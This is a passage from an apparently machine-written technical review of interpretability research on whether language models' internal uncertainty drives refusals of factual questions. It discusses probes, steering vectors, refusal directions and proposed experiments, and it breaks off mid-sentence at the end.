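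Some of the labels are also wrong, because Qwen judged its own answers and sometimes counted a false claim as a refusal. Asked who became US Treasury Secretary in January 2025, it replied that there was no such secretary, and this answer was one of the 147. Labels from a stricter grader, Gemini with web search, matched 87 percent of Qwen's, but 38 of the answers Qwen had labeled as refusals were labeled as wrong answers by Gemini. With Gemini's labels, the probe's margin over the classifier that uses the question's words fell from 7.7 to 3.9 points.

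Gemini also generated the questions and their reference answers, and nobody systematically checked the answers before the experiments. A later automated check of the 400 least-verified questions flagged 22 for a wrong answer or a false premise and another 43 as ambiguous. The study has one author, and none of its models has more than 4 billion parameters. The pattern in Qwen's refusals is clear enough to hold despite these problems, but the exact margins may be inaccurate.

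### Steering the first word of a refusal

To test whether the refusal direction in Qwen affects the model's output, Kazei then added the direction once to the state that enters the final step before the first word. The table shows the results for 30 questions of each kind. The strength of the added direction is relative to the length of the hidden state.

| Qwen's original response | Change to the hidden state | Starts like a refusal | Counts as a refusal |
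|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | None | 10% | 0% |
| Wrong answer | Towards refusal, 0.3 | 50% | 13% |
| Wrong answer | Towards refusal, 0.9 | 97% | 30% |
| Wrong answer | Towards refusal, 1.8 | 100% | 30% |
| Refusal | Away from refusal, 1.2 | 0% | 17% |
| Correct answer | Towards refusal, 0.9 | 63% | 13% |
| Correct answer | Away from refusal, 1.2 | 0% | 0% |

Steering could make Qwen start almost every response like a refusal, but only about a third of the wrong answers became real refusals. In the other cases, the model began with something like "As of 2024" and then gave an answer. Kazei got about the same share of refusals by supplying the opening word of the response without steering the hidden state. The direction therefore seems to affect refusal through the first word, after which the model continues as it would from any text that begins that way.

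Steering Qwen away from refusal didn't uncover hidden knowledge. Most of its new responses were wrong and only about 7 percent were correct, so its refusals were mostly appropriate, even if a recent date triggered them. Most answers that were already correct stayed correct under the same steering, so the steering direction doesn't seem to contain the facts themselves.

The result doesn't depend on one way of finding the direction. Kazei repeated the experiment with a sparse autoencoder latent for words such as "as", and with a vector optimised to produce a refusal opening. These two directions and the original are between 50 and 81 degrees apart, but each turned about a third of the wrong answers into refusals, so the experiment can't show which one Qwen normally uses.

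Gemma responded more strongly. A very large vector turned 87 percent of its wrong answers into refusals. Vectors shorter than the hidden state turned 30 to 40 percent into refusals, compared with 3 to 20 percent for random directions. Llama gave only 12 wrong answers that Kazei could use, too few for a clear result.

Kazei found no latent in Qwen that marks fabrication the way several mark refusal. The latents most typical of wrong answers were for topics and phrasing. Kazei concludes that Qwen attempts an answer by default and refuses only when something triggers a refusal, the reverse of the circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The search covered only one dictionary at one layer, so it could have missed a latent for fabrication. Still, Qwen refused no obscure questions, which fits Kazei's conclusion.

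The three models also differ in whether they represent correctness separately from refusal. In Llama, a probe for correct answers beat the text classifiers by 24.9 points on PopQA. The margin was still 20.8 points after Kazei removed the refusals, so Llama's hidden state contains information about whether an answer will be right, not just whether the model will refuse. The margin on PopQA was only 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for the larger Qwen3-4B, so size doesn't explain the gap.

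### Refusing for different reasons

A model may also refuse because a question is ambiguous or a request is unsafe. Researchers have studied safety refusal most, and it too corresponds to directions in the hidden state. If all refusals share one direction, a strong signal along it shows that the model is about to refuse, but not that it lacks a fact.

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared the three reasons in Qwen3-4B, using pairs of prompts that differ as little as possible. For missing knowledge, they replaced a real name with an invented one, so a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* became one about who wrote a novel called *Starlight Reverie*. For ambiguity, they removed a detail, such as the year that shows which *Casino Royale* film is meant. For each reason, they averaged the difference between the hidden states over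 64 such pairs and used the result as the direction.

Adding a direction in the middle layers made the model refuse more often. The model had confidently answered 1940 when asked when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance, but with the ambiguity direction added, it asked which bill the user meant. However, the model also refused more questions it should have answered, so adding a direction didn't simply make it better at recognising when to refuse.

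The three directions are only slightly similar. At the layers where steering worked best, the cosine was 0.19 between missing knowledge and safety, 0.16 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, and 0.09 between ambiguity and safety. Random directions in this model have cosines of about 0.02, so there is some overlap, but even a cosine of 0.19 is an angle of 79 degrees.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found much greater overlap between refusals due to missing knowledge and refusals for safety. They tested chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, and copies they trained further to refuse. The cosines ranged from 0.70 to 0.79, or angles of 37 to 46 degrees.

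The difference in methods probably explains much of the gap. Son and colleagues built 213 sets of four prompts, with two that call for refusal for different reasons and an answerable version of each. They kept only sets on which all six models behaved as intended, so both of their directions must include the difference between refusing and answering. Itai and colleagues didn't select their pairs this way, so their knowledge direction may mostly reflect the difference between real and invented names. Son and colleagues also report the cosine at the layer where it is highest.

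Their prompts may also make the two reasons for refusing look more alike. The knowledge prompts use the same templates as the safety prompts, including requests for somebody's phone number, but with an invented target. A model might refuse such a request for privacy reasons, as with Lu and colleagues' questions about fathers.

Son and colleagues also split each direction into a shared part and a remainder. For two directions of length 1 with cosine c, the length of the shared part is:

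√((1 + c)/2)

The overlap is less complete than the reported lengths of 0.92 to 0.95 suggest, because even two directions at right angles would give 0.71. The cosine of 0.19 from Itai and colleagues gives 0.77. The remainder, at 0.32 to 0.39, is large enough for the reasons to remain distinguishable.

Probes transfer better from safety refusals to knowledge refusals than the reverse. A probe trained to recognise safety refusals also classified 80 to 86 percent of the knowledge prompts correctly, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58 to 63 percent of the safety prompts correctly, where chance is 50 percent. Son and colleagues take this to mean that refusal for lack of knowledge depends more on information specific to that reason.

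These results suggest that a model's refusal is determined before the reason for it. The direction shared by knowledge and safety refusals is strongest between a quarter and halfway through the layers, while the difference between the two becomes clear only in the last few. Decoding the final-layer directions gives words such as "sorry" for the shared part. The difference between the directions gives words such as "presently" for knowledge refusals and "illegal" and "privacy" for safety refusals. Kazei's results also fit this account, because a direction that produces "as" in the last layer of Qwen would affect how a refusal starts, not how the model reached it. But being readable earlier doesn't prove that the shared direction causes the refusal.

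*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared the directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, most of the cosine similarities between these directions were between 0.4 and 0.6. Refusals on grounds of safety or content policy formed one group, and refusals of unclear or impossible requests formed another. Most of the directions were computed by subtracting the same average hidden state over harmless prompts, which by itself makes them more alike, so the real differences may be larger than the cosines suggest.

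Despite these differences, steering along any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. Stronger steering made the model refuse more of the prompts it should refuse, but also more harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing details.

Missing factual knowledge wasn't one of the 11 kinds, but the same could be true of it. A vector that makes a model refuse questions about Busu Bobaka might also make it refuse questions about Glenn Gould.

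## Whether internal uncertainty causes refusal

Steering a model into refusing doesn't show that its own uncertainty makes it refuse in ordinary use. For that to happen, the model's hidden state has to differ depending on whether it has the fact, and that difference has to change its output. Probes can't show that the difference changes the output, so researchers have to intervene on the hidden state.

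Experiments from 2026 seem to conflict on whether internal uncertainty causes refusal. In one, researchers raised and lowered a model's confidence, and its refusals changed accordingly. In others, models encoded almost perfectly that they couldn't answer a question but answered it anyway.

### Abstention as one of the options

The most direct evidence for a causal link comes from Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They took 1,000 hard factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark and gave each one four possible answers. The study has four phases:

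- In phase 1, the model has to choose one of the four answers. Its confidence is the probability it gives to its choice, after a rescaling that makes these probabilities match its accuracy on 1,000 other questions.
- In phase 2, the model sees the same questions with a fifth option, which is to abstain. The prompt warns that some questions may have no correct answer and says that it's "better to be safe than sorry". In fact, every question has a correct answer.
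- In phase 3, the researchers steer the model while it answers the phase 2 questions.
- In phase 4, the prompt tells the model to abstain if its confidence is below a stated threshold, which ranges from 0 to 100 percent.

OpenAI's GPT-4o got 63.7 percent of the questions right in phase 1. In phase 2 it abstained on 56.6 percent, got 30.0 percent right and got 13.4 percent wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only to 69.1 percent. Right answers fell by about 34 points and wrong ones by about 23, so more than half of the abstentions probably replaced right answers. But some of those right answers would have been lucky guesses, since the model had only four options.

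Confidence in phase 1 predicted which questions GPT-4o would abstain on in phase 2. A 10-point increase in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. Confidence predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty, topic and wording, or how closely Wikipedia search results matched it. But it left most of the variation unexplained, with a pseudo-R² of 0.106 on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit. Kumaran and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o abstains half the time at 77 percent confidence, but the coefficients they report for confidence alone imply about 56 percent, so the exact threshold is doubtful.

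In phase 4, the stated threshold and the model's confidence had about equally large effects on GPT-4o. The model didn't follow the threshold literally. When its confidence was 80 percent and the threshold was only about 46 percent, it was as likely to abstain as to answer.

Given the same instruction, Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, abstained less than 5 percent of the time until the threshold reached 80 percent. The researchers generated 20 rewordings and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100 percent. With that prompt, confidence predicted Gemma's abstentions too. A model can therefore have a usable confidence signal that barely affects abstention until the instruction is reworded.

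### Steering confidence in Gemma 3 27B

To test whether confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B in phase 3. They picked 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the two groups didn't differ in accuracy. For the steering vector, they used the difference between the two groups' average hidden states at the last token of the prompt.

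The researchers added or subtracted this vector on 500 other questions. Without steering, Gemma abstained about 28 percent of the time. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the strongest steering towards low confidence raised this rate to 66.5 percent, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0 percent.

The vectors were at most 6 percent as long as the hidden state, whereas Ferrando and colleagues used vectors about twice its length. Such a large effect from such small vectors makes it more likely that the model uses this direction in ordinary runs. But the experiment compared steered runs with unsteered runs rather than with runs steered by random vectors of the same length, so it's unclear how much of the effect random vectors would have caused.

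Steering changed how often Gemma abstained much more than it changed which questions it abstained on. When Gemma answered a third of the questions, it got 59.2 percent of those right, and when it answered 93 percent, it got 53.7 percent right. These figures imply that it got about half of the additional questions right. A model that used its uncertainty well would abstain mainly on questions it would otherwise get wrong.

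### What the mediation analysis measures

The steering might have worked by changing the model's confidence, or it might have made the model more willing to abstain at any given level of confidence. Kumaran and colleagues used mediation analysis to separate these possibilities by estimating how much of the steering's effect passed through a change in confidence.

Suppose a training course raises people's wages, and a researcher wants to know how much of the rise comes from better skills. The researcher estimates how much the course improves skills (a) and how much better skills raise wages among people with the same training (b). The product ab is the part of the rise that comes from better skills, and dividing it by the total rise gives that part as a percentage.

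Here the cause is the strength of the steering and the outcome is whether Gemma abstains. The step in between is the shift in confidence:

M = change in the probability of the best real answer − change in the probability of the abstain option

The total effect is −0.82 in log-odds of abstaining. The part that comes through the shift in confidence, ab, is −0.55, or 67.1 percent of the total. This share rises to 71.0 percent when the analysis also adjusts for each question's difficulty. In the main analysis, another 26.2 percent comes from a change in the model's willingness to abstain at a given confidence.

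The effect that remains after accounting for both routes is −0.32, or 39 percent of the total, which brings the sum of the percentages to about 132 percent. Kumaran and colleagues explain that effects on this scale don't add up exactly, and they treat only the relative sizes as meaningful.

A more serious problem is that M is almost the same thing as the outcome. Gemma always outputs its most likely option, so it abstains exactly when the abstain option is more likely than every real answer. Without steering, the best real answer has an average probability of 0.37 and the abstain option has 0.25. Suppose steering changes these to 0.30 and 0.34. Then M is −0.07 − 0.09 = −0.16, a drop larger than the original gap of 0.12, so the model abstains.

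Any intervention that makes Gemma abstain has to change this gap. A vector that only made the model more likely to output the digit 5 would also change it, and the analysis would attribute much of the effect to a shift in confidence. The steering vector has a similar problem, because the researchers chose the 50 questions by the gap between the best answer and the abstain option. The abstain option had an average probability of 0.12 in the high-confidence group and 0.27 in the low-confidence group, so the vector may partly represent a tendency to abstain.

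The 67 or 71 percent figure therefore adds little to the steering result. The link between phase 1 confidence and later abstention is better evidence that confidence matters, because the researchers measured confidence before the model could abstain. The link held in all four models they analysed, including a 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek and an 80-billion-parameter version of Qwen.

In a separate run, Kumaran and colleagues also asked each model to rate its phase 1 answer from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings predicted correctness less well than the probabilities did, but they helped predict abstention even after accounting for the probabilities. Abstention therefore seems to depend on more than how strongly the model favours one answer, although this part of the evidence is only correlational.

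### What a listed option changes

Abstaining is much easier for a model when it is a listed option than when the question is open. With a list, the model only has to output the digit 5 instead of one of four other digits. To abstain on an open question, such as which instrument Edmund Neupert played, it has to start a refusal and then continue it. When Kazei steered Qwen3-1.7B into starting a refusal, the model often failed to continue it.

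The answer options may also create the confidence signal. Kumaran and colleagues trained linear probes on Gemma's hidden states in phase 1. At the last token before the answer, a probe explained up to 58 percent of the variation in the model's confidence. At the last token of the question, before the options appeared, probes explained almost none. So Gemma's confidence here probably reflects how well the listed answers fit the question. Kossen and colleagues found a sign of uncertainty at the end of open questions, but the steering experiment doesn't show that this sign would affect Gemma's behavior.

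The prompt also matters because it states that some questions have no correct answer and encourages caution. Even so, Llama 3.1 70B abstained only 4 percent of the time, and the researchers left it out of the analysis. The other four models abstained 27 to 82 percent of the time. The results therefore describe models that abstain fairly often when a prompt encourages them to, and do little to explain why Llama almost never did.

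### Gaps that models encode but often ignore

When a prompt doesn't list an option to decline, models often answer questions even though their hidden states indicate that the questions are unanswerable. For example, Galeone and colleagues could identify invented subjects perfectly with a probe, but the chat version of Gemma 2 2B still fabricated answers about roughly 70 percent of them.

Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, studied questions that have no answer because they break a formal rule. One was the cotangent of −540 degrees, which is undefined. Another was the result of a line of Python code that applies a text operation to a number, which causes an error. In the paper's examples, models answered 0 to the first and "True" to the second.

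They tested eleven models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters on 800 mathematics prompts and 800 code prompts. To find a direction for impossibility, they removed the 100 main directions along which answerable prompts vary, since these mostly reflect topic and format, and then took the average difference between impossible and answerable prompts in what remained. This single direction separated new impossible prompts from answerable ones with an average AUROC of 0.939 and at least 0.841 for every model and dataset.

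Several checks suggest the direction reflects more than surface features. It still scored about 0.80 on a separate set of word problems in which answerable and unanswerable questions had matching lengths. It also separated impossible questions from possible ones much better than hard questions from easy ones (0.96 against 0.61). In six base models, a direction found the same way scored about 0.98 on the mathematics prompts, so models can encode impossibility before any chat training.

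Despite this, the four models whose responses Du and Hu examined closely almost never refused outright. They sometimes pointed out that something was undefined or would cause an error, but they often just gave an answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* similarly reports that models that write out their reasoning could recognise when a mathematics problem lacked necessary conditions, but still often failed to abstain.

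### What a small cosine shows

Galeone et al. and Du and Hu both explain these failures by the angle between the direction that detects a gap and the direction that produces refusal. If the two directions were the same, their cosine would be close to 1. Galeone et al. report cosines of 0.12 and −0.06 for two ways of constructing the detection direction. Du and Hu report an average cosine of 0.087 between their impossibility direction and the direction for safety refusals.

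The cosine of 0.12 between the detection and refusal directions may come largely from the choice of words. Galeone and colleagues built both directions from the output vectors of typical opening words. The detection direction raises words such as "Unfortunately" and "I" and lowers words such as "The" and "Paris". The refusal direction raises "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I", and lowers "The", "Yes", "is" and "It". Both therefore raise "I" and lower "The", but "It" has opposite signs in the two. If all the word vectors were equally long and at right angles, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11.

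The cosine is also small and positive in three other models, between 0.13 and 0.20. But the researchers used the same words in every model, so a similar result would be likely whether or not the models represent uncertainty in the same way.

Safety refusal may be the wrong comparison in Du and Hu's case, because there is no reason to expect a model that identifies an impossible calculation to respond as it would to a request for help with a crime. They therefore also computed a direction from the model's behaviour, by comparing impossible prompts on which it identified the problem with those on which it didn't. The average cosine between this direction and the impossibility direction was 0.40 in their main comparison. So a model's response to an impossible question is partly aligned with what it encodes about the question, even though neither is closely related to safety refusal.

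A direction can cause refusal even if it is orthogonal to the refusal direction. Suppose the first coordinate of a hidden state measures how unfamiliar a name is, and the second pushes towards refusal. The two directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their cosine is 0. If a later MLP copies the first coordinate into the second, it changes the state for an unfamiliar name from (1, 0) to (1, 1), and the model refuses because the name is unfamiliar. A small cosine therefore rules out only a direct effect, in which the signal itself raises the score of a refusal word.

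Galeone and colleagues' comparison between models shows that the angle doesn't determine behaviour. Llama 3.2 1B has a cosine of 0.20 and refused every question about an invented subject in their test, while Qwen2.5-1.5B refused about 40 percent. They conclude that the cosine doesn't predict whether a direction will steer a behaviour.

Their analysis of the output is more informative than the angle. In Gemma 2 2B, they report that the detection direction lowers the scores of refusal words such as "fictional" and raises the score of "The", which often starts a fabricated answer. This fits the version of the direction they computed from average hidden states, because adding it made the model fabricate more. It's harder to reconcile with the version they built from words, which they designed to favour "Unfortunately" over "The".

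They also decoded the last-layer state for a question about the capital of Norlandia, an invented country. The top token was "Nor", at about 99 percent probability, and removing the detection direction from that state hardly changed the result. A tendency to repeat the name therefore seems to outweigh any direct effect the detection signal has on the output. But the signal may already have influenced other parts of the state by the last layer, and removing it at that point wouldn't undo that influence.

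### Steering along the signal

In both studies, changing these signals often changed the model's behavior, so models do act on them at least to some extent. When Galeone and colleagues added the detection direction they had built from words, fabrication about invented subjects fell from about 70 to 40 percent, and the model still answered all 50 questions about real subjects.

Galeone and colleagues then rotated this direction by 15 degrees towards refusal and tested it on a harder set of questions. Refusals rose from 40 to 73 percent for obviously invented names and from 13 to 60 percent for plausible ones, with one new refusal among 55 questions about real subjects. They say that the rotation partly bridges the gap between detection and control, but they don't report how well the unrotated direction works on the harder set. On an easier set of 20 questions, the unrotated direction produced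 85 percent refusals and the rotated one 90 percent, a difference of one question. Their random-direction results for steering come from a separate test of output formatting.

Du and Hu steered four models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, adding the impossibility direction on answerable prompts and subtracting it on impossible ones. They counted how often the models treated an answerable prompt as invalid, and how often they stopped pointing out a problem they had originally noticed. They used random directions of the same length as a control throughout.

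Mistral-7B gave the most consistent results:

| Mistral-7B prompts | Change to the hidden state | Responses that changed, compared with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable mathematics | Add impossibility | +33 points |
| Impossible mathematics | Subtract impossibility | +38 points |
| Answerable code | Add impossibility | +35 points |
| Impossible code | Subtract impossibility | +44 points |

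Adding and subtracting the direction also each had an effect of more than 30 points on code in Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-14B. The effect on mathematics was less consistent. Neither change reached 30 points in Qwen3-14B, and only subtracting the direction did in two other models. Strong steering also made every model except Mistral produce broken text in about a third or more of its responses.

Language models helped label the responses, and the first author reviewed only the uncertain cases. When the researchers counted more of the original responses as noticing a problem, Mistral's effect on impossible code fell from 71 to 44 points. The exact effect sizes are therefore uncertain, but the difference from random directions is large in several models.

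Steering hardly ever made the models use refusal phrases. In 47 of the 48 conditions that Du and Hu could measure, such phrases became at most 5 points more common than with random directions. The models instead wrote that a value was undefined or that the code would raise an error. That is the correct response to an impossible question, but it isn't a refusal for lack of knowledge, because the response expresses knowledge the model has.

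The effects were weaker on questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer. The unsteered models almost never responded that the answer was missing, so Du and Hu had hardly any such responses to reverse. Adding the direction on answerable questions changed 4 to 24 percent more responses than adding random directions did.

*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* reports a better result on the same kind of question. The researchers searched for directions that made two open models abstain, kept one that worked, and found that it also reliably detected unanswerable questions. One direction can therefore both cause abstention and detect unanswerable questions, at least if researchers choose it for its effect on the output.

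### Connecting the signal to the output by hand

If a model encodes its uncertainty and only lacks a connection to the output, adding that connection should make it refuse. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Phenomenology of Hallucinations*, tried this in the base versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B. They trained a probe on a middle layer to distinguish easy factual questions from uncertain ones, then added its output to the score of a word such as "unsure":

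new score = original score + γ × P(uncertain)

P(uncertain) is the probe's estimate, and γ sets its weight. The test questions came from TruthfulQA and the obscure part of PopQA, where the models answered 20 to 30 percent correctly. Neither model refused any of the questions before the connection was added, but with it Llama refused 100 percent and Qwen refused 99.75 percent.

The result depends heavily on γ. In the toy model from earlier, Glenn Gould's best instrument scores 2.1 and the invented musician's scores 0.4. Suppose a probe estimates a 10 percent chance that the model is uncertain about Gould and a 90 percent chance that it is uncertain about the invented musician. With γ = 2, the scores for refusal are 0.2 and 1.8, so the model names Gould's instrument and refuses for the invented musician. With γ = 30, they are 3 and 27, so the model still refuses for the invented musician but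 also refuses for Gould.

Ruscio and Thompson report the refusal rate only for the uncertain questions, so their result doesn't show that the connected models would still answer easy ones. Refusing every question in the test also loses the 20 to 30 percent of answers that would have been right. The models' original refusal rate of zero is unsurprising because they are base models, which nobody had trained to refuse.

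The experiment shows that a separate probe can supply the missing step, but not that the model's own later layers could, because the researchers sent the signal around those layers. When they added the uncertainty direction to the hidden states for easy factual questions, the output nearly always changed. But Llama got stuck repeating itself 55 percent of the time and Qwen 16 percent, so adding the direction disrupted the models rather than simply making them cautious.

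Ruscio and Thompson's controls also gave mixed results. In the late layers of Llama, steering along the uncertainty direction changed the top token 66 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for random directions. In the middle and late layers of Qwen, the difference was one percentage point. They also claim that hidden states for uncertain questions have two to three times as many local dimensions as those for factual ones, but their figures for Llama 3.1 8B are 15.1 to 18.1 for uncertain questions and 11.8 for factual ones, which is about 1.3 to 1.5 times as many.

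### Why the results differ

The studies test different kinds of gap and give the models different ways to decline:

| Study | Models in the intervention | What is missing | How the model can decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | Often a fact about a real subject | Choose a listed option |
| Galeone and colleagues | Mainly Gemma 2 2B | Any knowledge of an invented subject | Write a refusal |
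| Du and Hu | Four models, 4 to 14 billion parameters | A valid answer to the question | Point out the problem |
| Ruscio and Thompson | Two base models, 3 billion parameters | Often an obscure fact, or resistance to a misconception | Output a word such as "unsure" |

Ren, Wang and colleagues, in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, distinguish uncertainty that comes from the question from uncertainty that comes from the limits of the model. An undefined cotangent is an example of the first kind, since even a larger model couldn't find a value for it. Not knowing which instrument Edmund Neupert played is an example of the second. Because a model might learn to handle one kind and not the other, Du and Hu's results are only indirect evidence about missing facts, and they restrict their main claims to impossible questions.

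Model size could also matter, since the Gemma model that Kumaran and colleagues steered is more than ten times as large as the one Galeone and colleagues studied in most detail. But the experiments' tasks and prompts differ too, so we can't tell which difference is responsible.

Ferrando and colleagues controlled refusals in Gemma 2 2B through a latent for unknown subjects, so a signal of unfamiliarity does affect this model's refusals. The directions and latents that Galeone and colleagues tested in the same model had weaker effects or none, but given Ferrando's result, this is weaker evidence than it seems that internal uncertainty and refusal are disconnected within a single model.

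A simple explanation that fits most of the results is that uncertainty raises the score for refusal, but often by too little to change the output. Suppose a model is asked which instrument an obscure musician plays, and its highest-scoring answer has a score of 0.6. Refusal starts at 0 and the model's uncertainty adds 0.4, so the model still names an instrument. If the prompt invites refusal and adds another 0.3, the total is 0.7 and the model refuses. The uncertainty adds the same amount in both cases, but it changes the output only when the prompt also invites refusal. This would explain why Gemma 3 27B responded so differently to two wordings of the same threshold instruction, and why Qwen2.5-7B stopped fabricating when Lu and colleagues allowed it to answer "I don't know". It remains a hypothesis, because none of these experiments measured both scores while varying the prompt and the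 uncertainty separately.

Even for Gemma 3 27B, it's unclear what the confidence signal measures. The questions in SimpleQA concern real subjects, some much better known than others, and Kumaran and colleagues didn't control for how familiar the model was with each one. Confidence could therefore partly reflect whether the model recognises the subject. If a wrong answer comes from a strong association, as in the cases Cheang and colleagues describe, confidence may be high, and the model will then answer even if its refusals closely follow its confidence.

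## Experiments that would test whether refusal tracks representational uncertainty

Representational uncertainty is how weakly or inconsistently the subject state determines the requested attribute. It is usually highest for subjects the model barely recognises, so comparing famous subjects with obscure ones can't show whether uncertainty or unfamiliarity makes the model refuse. To separate the two, researchers have to change the uncertainty without also changing how well the model recognises the subject, the default answer or the wording.

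### Four rival hypotheses

At least four hypotheses could explain when a model refuses a factual question:

- The decodability hypothesis is that a model refuses when its hidden state for the subject doesn't determine the requested fact. If it is right, refusal tracks representational uncertainty.
- The recognition hypothesis is that a model refuses when it doesn't recognise the subject, whether or not it has the fact.
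- The default-answer hypothesis is that a model without the fact refuses only if the relation supplies no easy default, such as "piano" for a musician.
- The wording hypothesis is that a model responds to cues in the text, such as a recent date, a question about somebody's father or a name that looks made up.

Each possibility has some support. Steering a confidence direction changed how often Gemma 3 27B abstained. In Gemma 2 2B, latents that activate on unknown subjects control refusals. Models fabricated more about the invented subjects in SyntHal when the relation was linear. Qwen3-1.7B refused only questions about recent events.

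The table shows what each hypothesis predicts, using a musician's instrument as the linear relation and a company's CEO as the nonlinear one. The predictions apply if the invented names look as real as the others.

| Question | Decodability | Recognition | Default answer | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known fact, linear | Answer | Answer | Answer | Usual rate for instrument questions |
| Known fact, nonlinear | Answer | Answer | Answer | Usual rate for CEO questions |
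| Unknown fact, known subject, linear | Refuse | Answer | Answer | Usual rate for instrument questions |
| Unknown fact, known subject, nonlinear | Refuse | Answer | Refuse | Usual rate for CEO questions |
| Invented subject, linear | Refuse | Refuse | Answer | Usual rate for instrument questions |
| Invented subject, nonlinear | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Usual rate for CEO questions |

The most informative questions ask about facts the model doesn't know about subjects it does know. Only the decodability hypothesis predicts that a model will refuse to name a famous musician's instrument because it lacks that fact. Questions about invented musicians distinguish the default-answer hypothesis from the recognition hypothesis. The predictions are about which questions a model refuses more often, because changing the prompt can raise or lower every refusal rate at once. Several of the hypotheses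 could be partly true.

Real questions for the two rows about unknown facts are hard to find. Lu and colleagues point out that a model may refuse a question about a real subject because it doesn't know the subject, because its training text lacked the fact, or because it failed to learn the fact. To separate these cases, researchers could count a subject as known if the model correctly answers at least two other questions about it. They could count the fact as missing if the model never answers correctly across several wordings of the question. Both checks need a prompt that requires an answer, because otherwise the model's refusals would help define the categories meant to explain them.

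Invented subjects are easier to find, but nobody can be sure that a name is new to the model. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) generates names from the letter patterns of real ones and removes any that match existing entities, but it doesn't claim that every name is absent from the models' training text. Lu and colleagues checked SyntHal against Wikipedia and Wikidata and found no matches for 2,995 of its 3,000 prompts.

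### Measuring uncertainty for one question

A relation's linearity is an average over many subjects, so it can't show whether a model is uncertain about one of them. The entropy of the answers that a map decodes from the subject state can. It is calculated like semantic entropy, but with the map's probabilities. In the toy model, Glenn Gould's state gives piano 85 percent, trumpet 14 percent and guitar 1 percent, for an entropy of 0.47 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The invented musician's state gives 44, 36 and 20 percent, for an entropy of 1.05 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three answers.

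In a real model, the linear probe from *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* could supply these probabilities. It learns a vector w and a number b for each possible answer y, and computes:

p(y | s) = exp(w_y · s + b_y) / Σ exp(w_y′ · s + b_y′)

The sum runs over all the listed answers. Valer and colleagues train the probe to match the probabilities the model gives when asked the full question, so they don't need to know the correct answers. The method does need a fixed list of possible answers, which is easy to write for instruments but nearly impossible for CEOs.

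Entropy can make a model seem to contain less information about a fact than it does. In the toy model, the obscure trumpeter has an entropy of 1.01, almost the same as the invented musician's, even though the map decodes the trumpeter's instrument correctly.

Agreement between maps can distinguish these two cases. Suppose a researcher fits a second map on different musicians and gets the same matrix but an offset of (0.1, 0.3) instead of (0.3, 0.1). Gould's state still decodes to piano and the trumpeter's to trumpet, but the invented musician's answer changes from piano to trumpet. With 20 or more maps, the share that produce the most common answer would measure how much the answer depends on the choice of examples.

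If every map has the same strong default, however, they will all agree on "piano" for an invented musician. Researchers therefore also need to know how far a subject's state moves the answer away from the default:

D = Σ p log(p/q)

Here p is the probability of each answer given the subject's state, and q is its probability under the default, which could come from the offset alone. In the toy model, D is 0.43 for Gould, 0.03 for the trumpeter and 0.003 for the invented musician. The trumpeter's state carries little information about his instrument, but about ten times as much as the invented musician's.

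A similar idea can detect relations for which a model gives nearly the same answer whatever the subject. Valer and colleagues propose a score that compares the entropy of the average answer distribution with the average entropy of the individual distributions:

collapse = 1 − [H(average p) − average H(p)] / log k

Here k is the number of possible answers. The score is 1 if every subject gets the same probabilities. A relation with a score near 1 would look very linear, since a constant is a linear map, but we couldn't use it to test whether a subject's state determines the answer.

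Agreement across paraphrases is another measure, but what it shows depends on whether the wording changes before or after the subject's name. Attention only reaches backwards, so "Edmund Neupert played the" and "Edmund Neupert was known for playing the" produce the same state at "Neupert". If the answers differ, the inconsistency must arise at later tokens. Changing the words before the name can also change the state at the name itself. Comparing both kinds of paraphrase would help show whether the representation of the subject is unstable or the model reads it inconsistently.

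### Measures for nonlinear relations

A measure based on a linear map gives misleading results for nonlinear relations. Linear maps failed on the company-CEO relation even when GPT-J named the CEO correctly, so such a measure would score the model as uncertain on facts it gets right. If the model then answered the questions, its answers would wrongly count against the decodability hypothesis.

Researchers could instead sample the model's own answers and compute their semantic entropy, using a prompt that requires an answer. They could also test directly how much the answer depends on the subject state. This involves replacing a company's state with the states of other companies and recording how much the probability of the original answer falls:

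dependence = log(probability with own state / probability with other states)

With invented numbers, a fall from 60 percent to 1 percent gives 4.1 nats, while a fall from 3 percent to 2 percent gives 0.4. The test doesn't assume a linear map and also works for instruments, so researchers can compare both kinds of relation on one scale. A high value doesn't mean the answer is true. If a model's association between Barack Obama and Chicago makes it name Chicago as his birthplace, the answer depends strongly on the model's hidden state for Obama, and the decodability hypothesis predicts a confident wrong answer.

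### Changing the attribute without changing recognition

The easiest new test of the default-answer hypothesis is to take the maps that Lu and colleagues fitted on real subjects and apply them to the invented ones, which they didn't do. This needs no intervention, and it would show whether the map for instruments predicts which instrument a model names for Busu Bobaka better than always guessing the model's most common fabrication.

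A test of the decodability hypothesis has to remove a fact from a subject's state while leaving the subject familiar. For musicians and their instruments, it could work as follows:

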